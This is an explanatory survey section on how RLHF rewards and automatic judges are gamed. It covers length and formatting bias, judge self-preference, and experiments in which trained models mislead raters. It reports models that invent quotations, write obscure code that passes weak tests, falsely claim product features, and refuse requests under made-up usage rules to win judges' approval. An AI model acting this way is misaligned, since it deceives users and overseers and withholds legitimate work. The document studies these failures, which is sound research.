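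In Condorcet's example, the solution is a policy that writes a, b and c with probability 1/3 each. Against a policy that always writes a, it wins with probability 1/2 when it writes a, 1/3 when it writes b and 2/3 when it writes c, for an average of 1/2.

The result is less obvious when the majorities differ in size. Suppose 90% of raters prefer a to b, 60% prefer b to c, and 60% prefer c to a. If each pair is compared equally often, a reward model ranks a first because of its large margin over b. A policy trained on that score would learn to produce a, which loses to c by 60 to 40. In the Nash solution, c has probability 2/3 and a and b have probability 1/6 each, because in a cycle of three, each answer's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two.

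The Nash solution is also less sensitive than a reward model to small changes in the group of raters. In an example by Munos and colleagues, the combined preferences of three nearly equal groups form a cycle. When one group grows from just under a third of the raters to just over a third, the output that the reward model scores highest changes, while the Nash solution barely changes.

A policy that trains against its own latest version can circle the equilibrium without settling. Munos and colleagues instead train the policy against a blend of its current and starting versions. They prove that, with a KL penalty and exact calculations, the policy's distance from the equilibrium shrinks at least as fast as in inverse proportion to the number of training steps.

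Munos and colleagues tested several versions of their method on Reddit summaries, with Google's PaLM 2 as the judge. The best version beat a policy trained with ordinary RLHF in 59.8% of comparisons. They say this doesn't prove their method is better, since the two policies relied on different learned models of the raters. The best version also beat all 13 other models, so the result doesn't show any advantage in handling cycles.

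Later tests have used artificial cycles. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) and *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) both built them from existing ratings by changing the criterion from one pair to the next, for example by comparing one pair on honesty and another on helpfulness. These tests can show that a preference model can learn cycles, but not that raters produce them often enough to matter.

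Nash learning doesn't always protect minority tastes. Liu, Long and colleagues prove that if one answer beats every other by a majority, Nash learning without a KL penalty produces that answer every time. In one of their examples, three answers form a cycle and a fourth beats each of them with 51% to 53% of the vote. The policy would always produce the fourth, though nearly half of the raters prefer the other answer in each comparison.

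The preference model also has to learn from the comparisons raters have made. If nobody has compared a with c, its prediction for that pair is a guess, though it isn't forced to be 80%, as a Bradley–Terry model's is.

Above all, Nash learning does not correct rater error. Suppose 70% of raters choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant correct one. There is no cycle, and the preference model can learn the 70% exactly, but the Nash solution is to give the wrong answer every time. If a wrong answer is part of a cycle, the policy will give it some of the time. Xing points out more generally that a preference model may capture what raters chose but not what they would have chosen after considering everything relevant. An even split may mean that two answers are equally good, or that one has a serious fault that most raters missed.

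Collecting more votes is an inefficient way to find such a fault. In Xing's model, halving the attention raters give to a difference roughly quadruples the votes needed to detect it, and if raters don't notice the difference at all, no number of votes will reveal it.

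## Longer answers and the automatic judges that prefer them

Length is an easy bias to study because counting words requires no judgement about quality. In the summarisation work described in earlier sections, raters tended to favour longer summaries, and the policies trained on their choices wrote longer ones. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of the apparent benefit of RLHF in other tasks came from length.

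The researchers trained Llama models with 7 billion parameters on three sets of preferences. WebGPT contains people's choices between long answers to general questions. Stack contains technical questions and answers from Stack Exchange, and the answer with more upvotes counts as preferred. RLCD contains conversations with artificial preferences, made by prompting a language model for good replies and for deliberately unhelpful ones.

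Answers became longer in all three settings. To separate length from everything else, the researchers sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after training within each band:

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before training (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
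| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, reward for length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of eight untrained answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The 2% figure for WebGPT is based on few answers, because the trained model's answers hardly overlapped in length with the starting model's. When the researchers tripled the weight of the KL penalty, which kept the answers shorter, the figure rose to 15%, but the total gain was much smaller.

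They then replaced the learned reward with one based only on length. An answer scored 1 − |length/L − 1|, where L was a target length. For WebGPT, L was 156 tokens, so an answer of 156 tokens scored 1 and one of 78 or 234 tokens scored 0.5. Policies trained on this reward had win rates within 2 points of those trained on the learned reward.

The win rates come from AlpacaFarm, which replaces human raters with 12 simulated annotators built on OpenAI's models. If an automatic judge scores long answers higher, win rates will rise whenever a policy learns to write them, and Singhal and colleagues warn that their judge may have this bias. The similar win rates therefore show that the test couldn't distinguish a learned reward from a crude one, but they don't show how much either kind of training improved the answers.

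### Whether longer answers are better

The comparison within bands shows that the WebGPT policy learned little besides length, as measured by the reward model's scores. The policies' extra length might still have been useful, because a longer answer can explain more.

On WebGPT, the policy trained for length alone averaged 118 tokens and the one trained on the learned reward averaged 230, but their win rates against the starting model were almost equal. The extra 112 tokens seem to have added very little, even for judges that may prefer longer answers. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model didn't improve the win rate on WebGPT, although it did on Stack.

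Stack is the clearest case of useless length. The researchers removed preference pairs until the preferred answer was shorter as often as it was longer, then trained a new reward model. The resulting policy's answers averaged 148 tokens, and the simulated annotators preferred them to the original policy's 257-token answers 57% of the time, although a bias towards length would have favoured the original policy. But balancing the pairs in the same way made answers on RLCD less popular, and on WebGPT it produced a reward model that predicted people's choices only 52.6% of the time.

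Part of the objection still holds, because asking for a moderately longer answer may well bring out useful detail. Training for length alone produced longer answers on WebGPT and RLCD without a KL penalty than with one, but win rates were lower, at 53% and 51%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged repetition, so the policy had to lengthen answers by adding description.

The reward models amplified a weak tendency in their data. Always choosing the longer answer would match 55.7% of the preferences in WebGPT, but the reward model's scores for different answers to the same question correlated with length at 0.72. The reward models gave the two answers in most training pairs nearly equal scores. Their confident predictions, right or wrong, mostly favoured the longer answer. Much of the length bias therefore came from reward-model error rather than from any preference the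 raters had for longer answers.

### Formatting, flattery and jargon

Formatting is also easier to change than content. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) compared preferred and rejected answers in two collections, one from Chatbot Arena, where people had voted on the answers, and one from AlpacaEval, a benchmark that uses GPT-4 as the judge.

| | People preferred | People rejected | GPT-4 preferred | GPT-4 rejected |
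|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average words | 192 | 160 | 325 | 239 |
| With a list | 38.8% | 31.7% | 61.7% | 50.0% |
| With bold text | 7.6% | 4.5% | 42.8% | 16.8% |
| With emojis | 0.7% | 0.6% | 2.0% | 1.4% |

These counts don't prove that formatting wins votes, since better models may use more of it. To test this for the automatic judges, the researchers built pairs of answers that were identical except for one feature. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold text 89.5% of the time, the one with emojis 86.8% and the one with a list 75.8%. The evidence about people is only correlational, and it suggests a weaker preference for lists and bold text and little or none for emojis.

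A reward model can learn such a bias from very few examples. Zhang and colleagues removed every answer with lists or bold text from a preference dataset, then added a small number of pairs in which the formatted version was preferred. When these pairs made up 0.7% of the data, the reward model's preference for lists rose from 51.0% to 77.5%, and its preference for bold text from 57.5% to 88.0%. Policies trained on biased reward models used the formatting more often. Removing known biases doesn't necessarily reduce others. After one public reward model had extra training against several biases, its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

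In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues asked people and models to judge the same pairs of answers. They studied length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate one of these features, then rewrote the result to tone it down, so that both versions shared any side effects of rewriting. One jargon-filled answer about exercise begins "Physical activity facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis". For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the researchers used their majority vote as the standard.

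The models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations, compared with 50% expected from random choices. The researchers built the pairs to isolate features that were likely to mislead, so this figure isn't an error rate for ordinary answers. Reward models did worst on vagueness and jargon, where their choices conflicted with the majority in more than half of the cases. Language models acting as judges chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. Extra training on examples that marked the exaggerated version as worse reduced the overall conflict rate only to 32.5%.

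The reward models disagreed with people least over lists, at about 15%, because both favored them. In a sample of the reward models' training data, people had chosen the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when the other answer had none. If people overvalue lists, this test counts the reward model's matching preference as correct, so it measures the reward models' errors but not the raters'.

### A reward for sounding like a lawyer

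When a reward measures only surface features, a policy can score well without doing its task. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, on yes-or-no legal questions. Their reward gave citations a weight of 1.0, legal terms 0.7 and length 0.3. They instructed the model to finish with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No", but a correct answer added nothing to the reward.

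During training, the reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7. Sahoo and Shenk also recorded a "true reward" that they didn't use in training. It was 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong answer and 0 for no answer, and it stayed near zero throughout. Yet on 320 new questions, the share the model answered correctly fell from 50.0% to 7.2%.

The true reward stayed flat during this collapse because guessing and not answering both score close to zero. Before training, the model answered 90% of all questions (50% right, 40% wrong), for an average true reward of 0.10. Afterwards it answered only 10.9% (7.2% right, 3.7% wrong), for an average of about 0.04. A developer who watched only the true reward would have missed the change.

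Answers were probably missing mainly because the outputs were too long. The researchers capped outputs at 256 tokens, and by the second half of training the average output was 250 tokens. The required line came last, so the cap may often have cut it off. The model may also have learned to avoid committing to an answer. Running the model with a higher cap would help distinguish these explanations.

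It is also unclear whether the model's legal reasoning got worse. When it did answer, it was right 65.7% of the time, up from 55.6%, but this covers only about 35 answers. On a smaller test, it got one of five right.

Sahoo and Shenk's experiment isolates the causal variant of Goodhart's law, since adding citations raises the score without making the answer more likely to be correct. It also shows that a small bonus for correctness wouldn't make short correct answers competitive. A bare "Answer: Yes" would score about −1.1, while outputs in the second half of training averaged about 1.0, so correctness would have to earn more than about 2 points. Because Sahoo and Shenk wrote the reward by hand and trained one model once, their experiment doesn't show that human raters would teach a model the same behaviour.

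The researchers' warning signs also failed. Their score for detecting answers that merely looked expert used the same features as the reward and depended mostly on length. After training, nearly every answer scored close to the maximum, so the score no longer distinguished between them. A separate check on the form of citations passed all 12 case names it found, including five mentions of "Boxx v. Long". Only a search of a case database could establish whether the cases exist.

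### Rankings that adjust for style

Voters on Chatbot Arena also see an answer's length and formatting immediately, while checking its content takes effort. In August 2024, the site introduced a version of its ranking that adjusts for style, which Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang explain in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. Their equation resembles the one that Stiennon and colleagues used in 2020 to adjust for length, with added terms for headers, bold text and lists.

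The length term is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum. A 20-token difference therefore gives only 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens. The votes determine the weight of each term, so wins that a chatbot's style predicts don't raise its score.

Smaller chatbots such as GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading ones after the adjustment, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose. Length had by far the largest effect. Li and colleagues point out that the adjustment can remove deserved credit, because writing out the reasoning for a hard question makes an answer both longer and better, and the equation treats the extra length the same as padding. They propose randomised trials to measure the effect of style properly.

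A dispute over Meta's Llama 4 in April 2025 showed why the adjustment matters. Meta's announcement reported a Chatbot Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" (quoted in Willison, 2025), but Meta released a different model for download. LMArena, which ran Chatbot Arena, later published more than 2,000 votes on comparisons involving a Llama 4 model. It wrote that Meta should have made clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

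The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version's answers in the published votes were consistently longer and more heavily formatted. The released version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it, according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Meta replied that it experiments with many versions. The rules didn't specifically forbid customised models, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*.

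The ranking was a circular evaluation of the experimental version, because Meta had tuned it for human preference and voters then graded it by their preferences. The fall to 32nd place may reflect differences in substance as well as style between the two versions.

Later that month, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emojis and tone to the adjustment, because newer models had begun to sound more emotional. Very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of comparisons. But with all the features in one equation, length had a coefficient of 0.238, while no tone coefficient was larger than 0.043 in size and the emoji coefficient was almost zero. Very positive answers probably won partly because they were longer or came from stronger models. With the extra adjustment, the experimental Llama 4 and Grok-3 dropped in the ranking and Claude 3.7 rose.

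Adjusting for style doesn't prevent a developer from choosing which model to submit. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that some companies tested models privately on the site and published only selected scores. This is best-of-n selection with voters in place of a reward model. If ten versions are equally good, the highest of their scores will on average be about 1.5 standard errors too high through luck alone. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes several of the paper's figures, including its estimate that open models made up 8.8% of the leaderboard, which LMArena puts at 40.9%.

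Style adjustment has since become routine. Arena, as the site is now called, publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings with and without it. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, an independent tracker, lists the adjusted text ranking as the default view in October 2026. A rival ranking, described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025), adjusts for loading time as well as style. These adjustments only correct for features that someone measures, so counting words or headers won't remove the votes a chatbot gains by making false claims sound well supported.

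### The best output of an automatic judge

Automatic judges are cheaper than voters, and many of them grade an output without a human-written reference. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, argue that this makes a judge equivalent to a model that writes. Suppose a metric M gives a score M(x, y) to output y for source text x. Some output must score highest:

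g(x) = argmax over y of M(x, y).

The procedure g takes a source text and returns an output, so it is a translator or summariser. No system can score higher than g under M, even if it produces something better than g(x). A system that keeps improving its score will therefore approach g, however good or bad g is.

One example is a German sentence about a man who isn't ill but has a mighty "Kater", which can mean either a hangover or a tomcat. The metric Prism-src scores a translation by how probable it is under a translation model. It gave −1.6 to the correct human translation and a higher score, −0.4, to one saying that the man "has only one powerful cat".

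Finding g(x), the text a metric scores highest, would mean searching every possible text, but simple approximations worked well. For a metric called COMET-QE, the researchers kept the highest-scoring candidate from an existing translation model's list. This method scored 0.478 on German to English, compared with 0.347 for the best system in a 2019 competition. By metrics that compare outputs with human references, the texts found this way were often average or worse.

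Deutsch and colleagues then used these high-scoring texts as references and measured how similar other systems' outputs were to them. Across systems, the average correlation between this similarity and the original metric's score was 0.95 for Prism-src, 0.92 for COMET-QE and 0.88 for QuestEval, a summarisation metric. Grading systems with one of these metrics was therefore close to grading them by their similarity to texts the metric scores highly.

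The scores of human translations are stronger evidence that the metrics are biased than the high correlations, which could arise because good translations tend to resemble one another. On German to English, Prism-src ranked all but one of the competing systems above the human translation. The similar result for QuestEval is weaker evidence because it used the CNN and Daily Mail references, whose faults earlier sections described. The researchers couldn't afford new human ratings, and they acknowledge that an earlier study of Prism-src found no evidence of harm to its rankings.

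The argument also applies to people. A panel of raters who see no reference has a highest-rated output, and the panel can't reward anything better. The important questions are how good that output is and how easily a policy can find it. The best output under a metric that uses a reference is the reference itself, but a system can't search for it at test time if the reference is hidden. When a chatbot is the judge, its highest-rated output g is not the same as the answer it would write. The chatbot may recognise a better answer than it can produce, or overrate a worse one.

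### Judges that make the same mistakes

A reward model and an evaluation metric do the same job, since each takes an output and returns a score. Yet *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) found that researchers study them in largely separate literatures, with fewer than 10% of citations crossing between the two. The different names can hide circular evaluation, because a developer may train with a "reward model" and test with a "metric" that has the same weaknesses.

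The separation also causes practical problems. One benchmark's creators concluded that judging difficult translations required more sophisticated reward models, but they hadn't tried any translation metrics. Gehrmann tested CometKiwi, a small metric from 2022. On translations into Chinese, it picked the better translation 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. It did much worse than GPT-4o on translations into English, so it wasn't a general replacement, but it should have been part of the comparison.

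In another test, Gehrmann asked language models whether an article supported a summary's claims. Two reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, gave the same verdict 89% of the time, while the human labellers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

The language models in this test matched the human labels only about 70% to 74% of the time, so their higher agreement with each other doesn't show that they are better judges. If two judges each match the human labels 72% of the time and make independent mistakes, they will agree on 0.72² + 0.28², or about 60%, of the summaries. To agree on 89%, both must contradict the human label on more than a fifth of the summaries.

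Some of those labels must be wrong. If people's mistakes are independent, 73% agreement implies that each label has about a 16% chance of being wrong, so even a perfect judge would match only 84% of them. The two models both disagreed with the same label more often than wrong labels alone would explain, which suggests that they also shared some errors. A metric trained on this dataset correlated better with the labels than any of the language models did. It may have learned to check summaries better, or it may have learned the labellers' habits.

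Gehrmann recommends that the two fields share methods but, citing Goodhart's law, warns against using one kind of score in place of the other.

### Judges that favour their relatives

Judges may also favour outputs from models related to themselves. This bias is hard to measure because a strong model that prefers its relatives' answers may be right to do so. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's scores for its own answers with separate "gold" judgements of their quality, rather than with its scores for other models' answers.

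*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a judge's measured bias toward its own model family depends on the method used. Four families of open models judged one another's answers to 194 prompts, with no judge rating its own outputs. The obvious measure compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others. By that measure, the Qwen judge looked strongly biased, at 16 percentage points, and the Yi judge looked unbiased. But Qwen's answers were the best of the four and Yi's the worst, so the measure didn't separate bias from answer quality.

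The researchers instead kept the answers fixed and changed the judge:

| Answers from | Support from the same family's judge | Average support from the other judges |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% |

Every judge favoured its own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 points, and Qwen and Yi were about equally biased. Adding human verdicts to the analysis barely changed the effect, although the two human judges agreed on only 266 of 400 pairs. The average bias of 6.7 points is much larger than the typical gap of about 1 point between neighbouring models in the top ten of one version of AlpacaEval.

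Familiarity may explain much of the bias. On average, the judges' own models assigned about twice as much probability to each token in an answer from their own family as to a token in an answer from another family. Accounting for this difference reduced the family effect by 61%, though the researchers don't claim that familiarity caused the effect. The models were older, and the judges were inconsistent, picking a different winner in 55.4% of comparisons when the two answers swapped places.

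Other measurements differ on which model families are biased. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges favoured their own families after controlling for quality, but that Llama and Mistral judges didn't. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges favoured their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 points, while a Qwen judge was 2.8 points harsher on its own family. The bias evidently depends on the model version and the task, so a developer can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount.

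### Separate judges for training and testing

One common precaution is to train a policy with one judge and test it with another. This works when the policy exploits a mistake that only the training judge makes. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues used verdicts from a large OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, to train smaller Qwen judges, and then trained policies against those judges. When the judges scored answers without reasoning first, the policies' training scores rose while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell, which revealed the over-optimisation.

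The precaution failed when the training judges reasoned before scoring. These policies earned high scores from gpt-oss-120b too, and the researchers found out why by reading the outputs. A policy would refuse the request, invent a usage rule that prohibited it, and then declare the refusal appropriate. This also worked on GPT-4.1, the usual judge for the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark. On creative writing, GPT-4.1 preferred one such policy to Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

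The test judges weren't fully independent. The training judges had learned from gpt-oss-120b's verdicts and reasoning, and GPT-4.1 comes from the same company. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) had a similar overlap in some runs, with GPT-OSS-20B as the training judge and the larger GPT-OSS-120B as the test judge. A test judge from another company would be safer, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 come from different companies and still agreed more often than their accuracy would predict.

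Using a new judge in automatic grading is therefore like using new raters for InstructGPT. It can show that a policy has learned one judge's quirks, but it will also give high scores to whatever most judges overrate. Groups of judges, like ensembles of reward models, keep their members' shared biases, as *Judging the Judges* (2026) acknowledges. The paper also describes a filter that discards the outputs on which judges disagree most, and warns that these could include cases where only one judge correctly identified a safety problem.

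## Wrong answers that convince raters

A confident tone is harder to adjust for than length, because you can't measure how much it misleads raters without knowing which claims are false. Hosking and colleagues first asked what a single preference score leaves out, then checked outputs themselves to find the false claims.

Researchers collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions, some written by four language models and some by people. One group of crowdworkers marked each output for ten kinds of error, such as refusing a reasonable request, going off topic or stating something false. A different group scored the same outputs overall from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers then fitted an equation that predicts the score from the marked errors. Refusals lowered the score most, while false statements and misreadings of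 the request lowered it much less.

Raters may not mind false statements much, or they may not notice them. The experiment from the first section, in which hidden instructions made models sound cautious or authoritative, suggests that they often don't notice. This table gives the share of answers that crowdworkers and the researchers marked as factually wrong, leaving out refusals:

| Tone | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
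|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported more than half as many errors as the researchers did in cautious answers, but less than a tenth as many in authoritative ones. The researchers checked only a subset of the answers, and their percentages match 12 errors in 59 answers, 6 in 48 and 14 in 57. These counts are too small to establish that authoritative answers contain more errors. But the researchers found a higher error rate in authoritative answers than in cautious ones, whereas it would have to be about two thirds lower if tone hadn't affected the crowdworkers.

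Crowdworkers were instructed to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. They earned 60 pence for each pair of answers and a median of more than £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes on a pair, which is little time to check two answers for seven kinds of error.

Answers that sounded more assertive also got higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. A reward model trained on such scores would probably learn to favour assertiveness. Llama 2, which Meta had trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of rated quality. Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, because the models differed in other ways too. A stronger test would compare one model before and after that training.

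### The same model before and after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, made this comparison on two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Several people with no time limit had already established the correct answer. In the programming task, another model of the same size wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all of about 34 tests.

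For the reading task, the researchers trained one policy against a reward model trained to predict people's ratings of similar arguments, and another against a reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes. For the programming task, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they wrote a rule based on a pilot study, in which raters had typically tried two or three simple tests on each program. The rule rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. Its correlation with raters' verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between one rater's verdicts and another's, and 0.49 between true correctness and raters' verdicts.

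The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the reading answers and 10 students with Python experience to judge the programs. They screened the raters in a practice round and paid more for correct verdicts. Raters had three minutes for each reading question, with the passage in front of them. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read. Raters had ten minutes for each program, which they could run on their own tests.

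| | Reading, reward from task ratings | Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in raters' approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that raters accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases, so the extra approval was almost entirely undeserved. Raters judging the reading answers did worse than chance after the model was trained on task ratings. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, roughly 100 in each case, so harder questions can't explain the rise. Less effort by the raters can't explain it either, because the reading raters used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained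 model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

The untrained reading model also defended wrong answers, but clumsily. It sometimes began by arguing for one option and ended by arguing for the other. The trained models argued consistently and supplied more convincing evidence, some of it invented. On a question about what would follow from redirecting funds to open-access journals, the trained model chose the wrong option and supported it with a made-up quotation full of economic statistics. A rater agreed, explaining that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

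The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching. Raters who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on the few simple tests they wrote, which the programs tended to pass. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but the rater found its mistake because the code was clearly structured.

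Wen and colleagues also looked for a way to detect these errors without raters. They tried an existing detector that uses a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at spotting flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it in response to a trigger, but it did little better than chance on the programs from ordinary training against the two-test rule.

### What the reward models could see

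Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on these experiments but came to doubt them after reading the code. They explain why in *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?*, which they posted on LessWrong in December 2025.

Chandna and colleagues object mainly to the reading task. The reward models received the question, the two options and the argument, but not the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The policy received only the first 482 tokens of the passage. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether these openings contained enough information to answer the questions, and it judged that about 88% did not. Without that information, a policy can learn to be persuasive but not to be right. When they reran the original code, the trained policy chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

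They then gave both the policy and the reward model the whole passage. This required a newer model, Llama 3.1, because the original model couldn't read texts that long. They also had the policy reason before answering, and their new prompts marked which quotations matched the passage word for word. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, but it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment.

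When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. Most of the improvement in accuracy therefore came from using the full passages. The fall in accuracy with the original code must have depended partly on the older model or its prompts.

Wen and colleagues replied that they left out the information by design, because a reward model without the article stands in for a rater who doesn't have time to check a long text. They noted that developers with limited computing power often cut long texts too. They also said they never instructed or explicitly rewarded the model to deceive anyone. An appendix to their paper lists the reward model's inputs without the article, but it leaves the article out of the policy's inputs too, so few readers would have noticed that the reward model didn't see it. The paper doesn't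 mention that the policy saw only the article's opening.

The reply is more convincing about the reward model than about the policy. Some raters do judge answers they can't check, such as visitors to Chatbot Arena who ask questions because they don't know the answers. But even a hurried rater with the article can look up one quotation, which the reward model couldn't do. And hiding most of the passage from the policy removes its best alternative to bluffing without imitating any limitation of raters.

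The evidence about raters still stands, because Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human ratings. People who had the passage in front of them accepted about two thirds of the trained models' wrong answers, whatever produced those answers. We also don't know whether raters would be fooled by the 28% of answers that were still wrong in the repaired experiment. But the claim that ordinary RLHF produces an effect of this size on reading questions no longer holds. When the policy can find the right answer and the reward model can recognise it, training is much less likely to teach persuasion instead.

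The programming result is better supported. The experiment's code also cut off the problem description in about a third of cases and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun this task, but they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. A reward that checks two easy tests will favour programs that pass easy tests, with or without these faults. But the original researchers wrote that reward by hand, so the experiment shows what happens if a reward checks as little as raters do, not that a reward model trained on raters' choices would have the same effect.

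### Judging after the consequences

If raters accept wrong answers because they can't check them, adding more raters won't help, but giving them better evidence might. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used what they call hindsight feedback, in which raters see what happened after they followed a chatbot's advice.

Their main test was a simulated shop. A customer wants a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and asks a chatbot about three options. The chatbot can see every product's features but the customer can't. The researchers scored the result directly. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. Otherwise the score is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $625 when the cheapest suitable television costs $500 scores 0.8.

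A larger language model played the customer and supplied the ratings for training. When it rated the chatbot right after the conversation, its satisfaction ratings rose during training while the true score fell below zero. One chatbot trained this way claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. When the simulated customer instead learned whether the purchase met the requirement before giving a rating, both satisfaction and the true score rose.

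Liang and colleagues then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people, who rated them twice on a five-point scale:

| Chatbot trained on | Rating before outcome | Rating after outcome | True score | Regretted the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight ratings | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

An evaluation that used only immediate ratings would have found the two chatbots equally good. Those ratings had a detectable correlation with the true score for the chatbot trained on hindsight ratings, but not for the one trained on immediate ratings. This is a simple example of Goodhart's law, because immediate ratings stopped predicting the outcome for the chatbot trained on them.

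Real outcomes can take years, so Liang and colleagues had a model simulate them. They argue that the simulation can be inaccurate and still remove the incentive to mislead, as long as it doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the customer. An exaggerated claim might still persuade the customer to buy, but it can't change whether the simulated television has 8K resolution.

A chatbot could still exploit anything the outcome doesn't reveal. In the human study, people who bought nothing learned nothing more, so they wouldn't have found out if a chatbot had wrongly told them that no product was suitable. Buyers learned whether their purchase met the requirement, but not whether the chatbot had kept quiet about a cheaper product. The test also covered only ten shopping scenarios with prepared replies. The consequences of advice about a career or an illness are much harder to simulate, and the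 researchers acknowledge this difficulty for long chains of events.

### Critiques and separate checks

Raters can also get help before they decide. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to critique summaries, and people who read the critiques found about 50% more flaws. Wen and colleagues note that this work, unlike most tests of such assistance, included subtle, misleading errors.

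Critiques can mislead raters too. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, found that models reviewing code sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. If developers train a critic on raters' opinions of its critiques, it may learn to write objections that convince raters even when they're wrong, as a policy can learn to do with its answers. A critic closely related to the policy may also miss the policy's errors, just as related judges share mistakes.

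Another remedy is to replace the overall verdict with narrower questions. In the comparison of news summaries, raters agreed far more about whether a summary contained a given fact than about how good it was. Hosking and colleagues found that asking about errors first changes the overall score. Raters who only gave a score put the model Falcon slightly ahead of the model MPT, by 3.79 to 3.76, while those who had just checked for errors put MPT ahead, by 3.77 to 3.66. Falcon's outputs misrepresented the request 8.1% of the time, and MPT's 3.1%. The gaps in score are small, but the second ranking fits the marked errors better.

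Tone still influences raters when they are asked narrower questions, however. The crowdworkers who missed most of the errors in authoritative answers had been asked about factual accuracy in a separate question. They also marked answers as factually wrong more often when the researchers had deliberately paired the answers with the wrong prompt, although this made the statements no less true. Their overall impression of an answer had affected how they judged its accuracy.

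An automatic check of quotations avoids this problem because a computer can compare a quotation with its source regardless of tone. It would have caught the invented statistics about open-access journals. But it would have passed another of Wen's examples, in which the trained model supported a wrong answer with real sentences selected from the passage to fit it. A policy can also pass a check of individual facts by stating fewer of them, as Eisenstein's policies did when they wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers.

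### Answers that can be checked

For some tasks, developers can set the reward without raters. Wen and colleagues trained their models again, rewarding them for correct answers or for passing every programming test. This time correctness improved, and raters accepted wrong outputs far less often than after the original training. Raters' confidence in a program also became a better guide to whether it worked.

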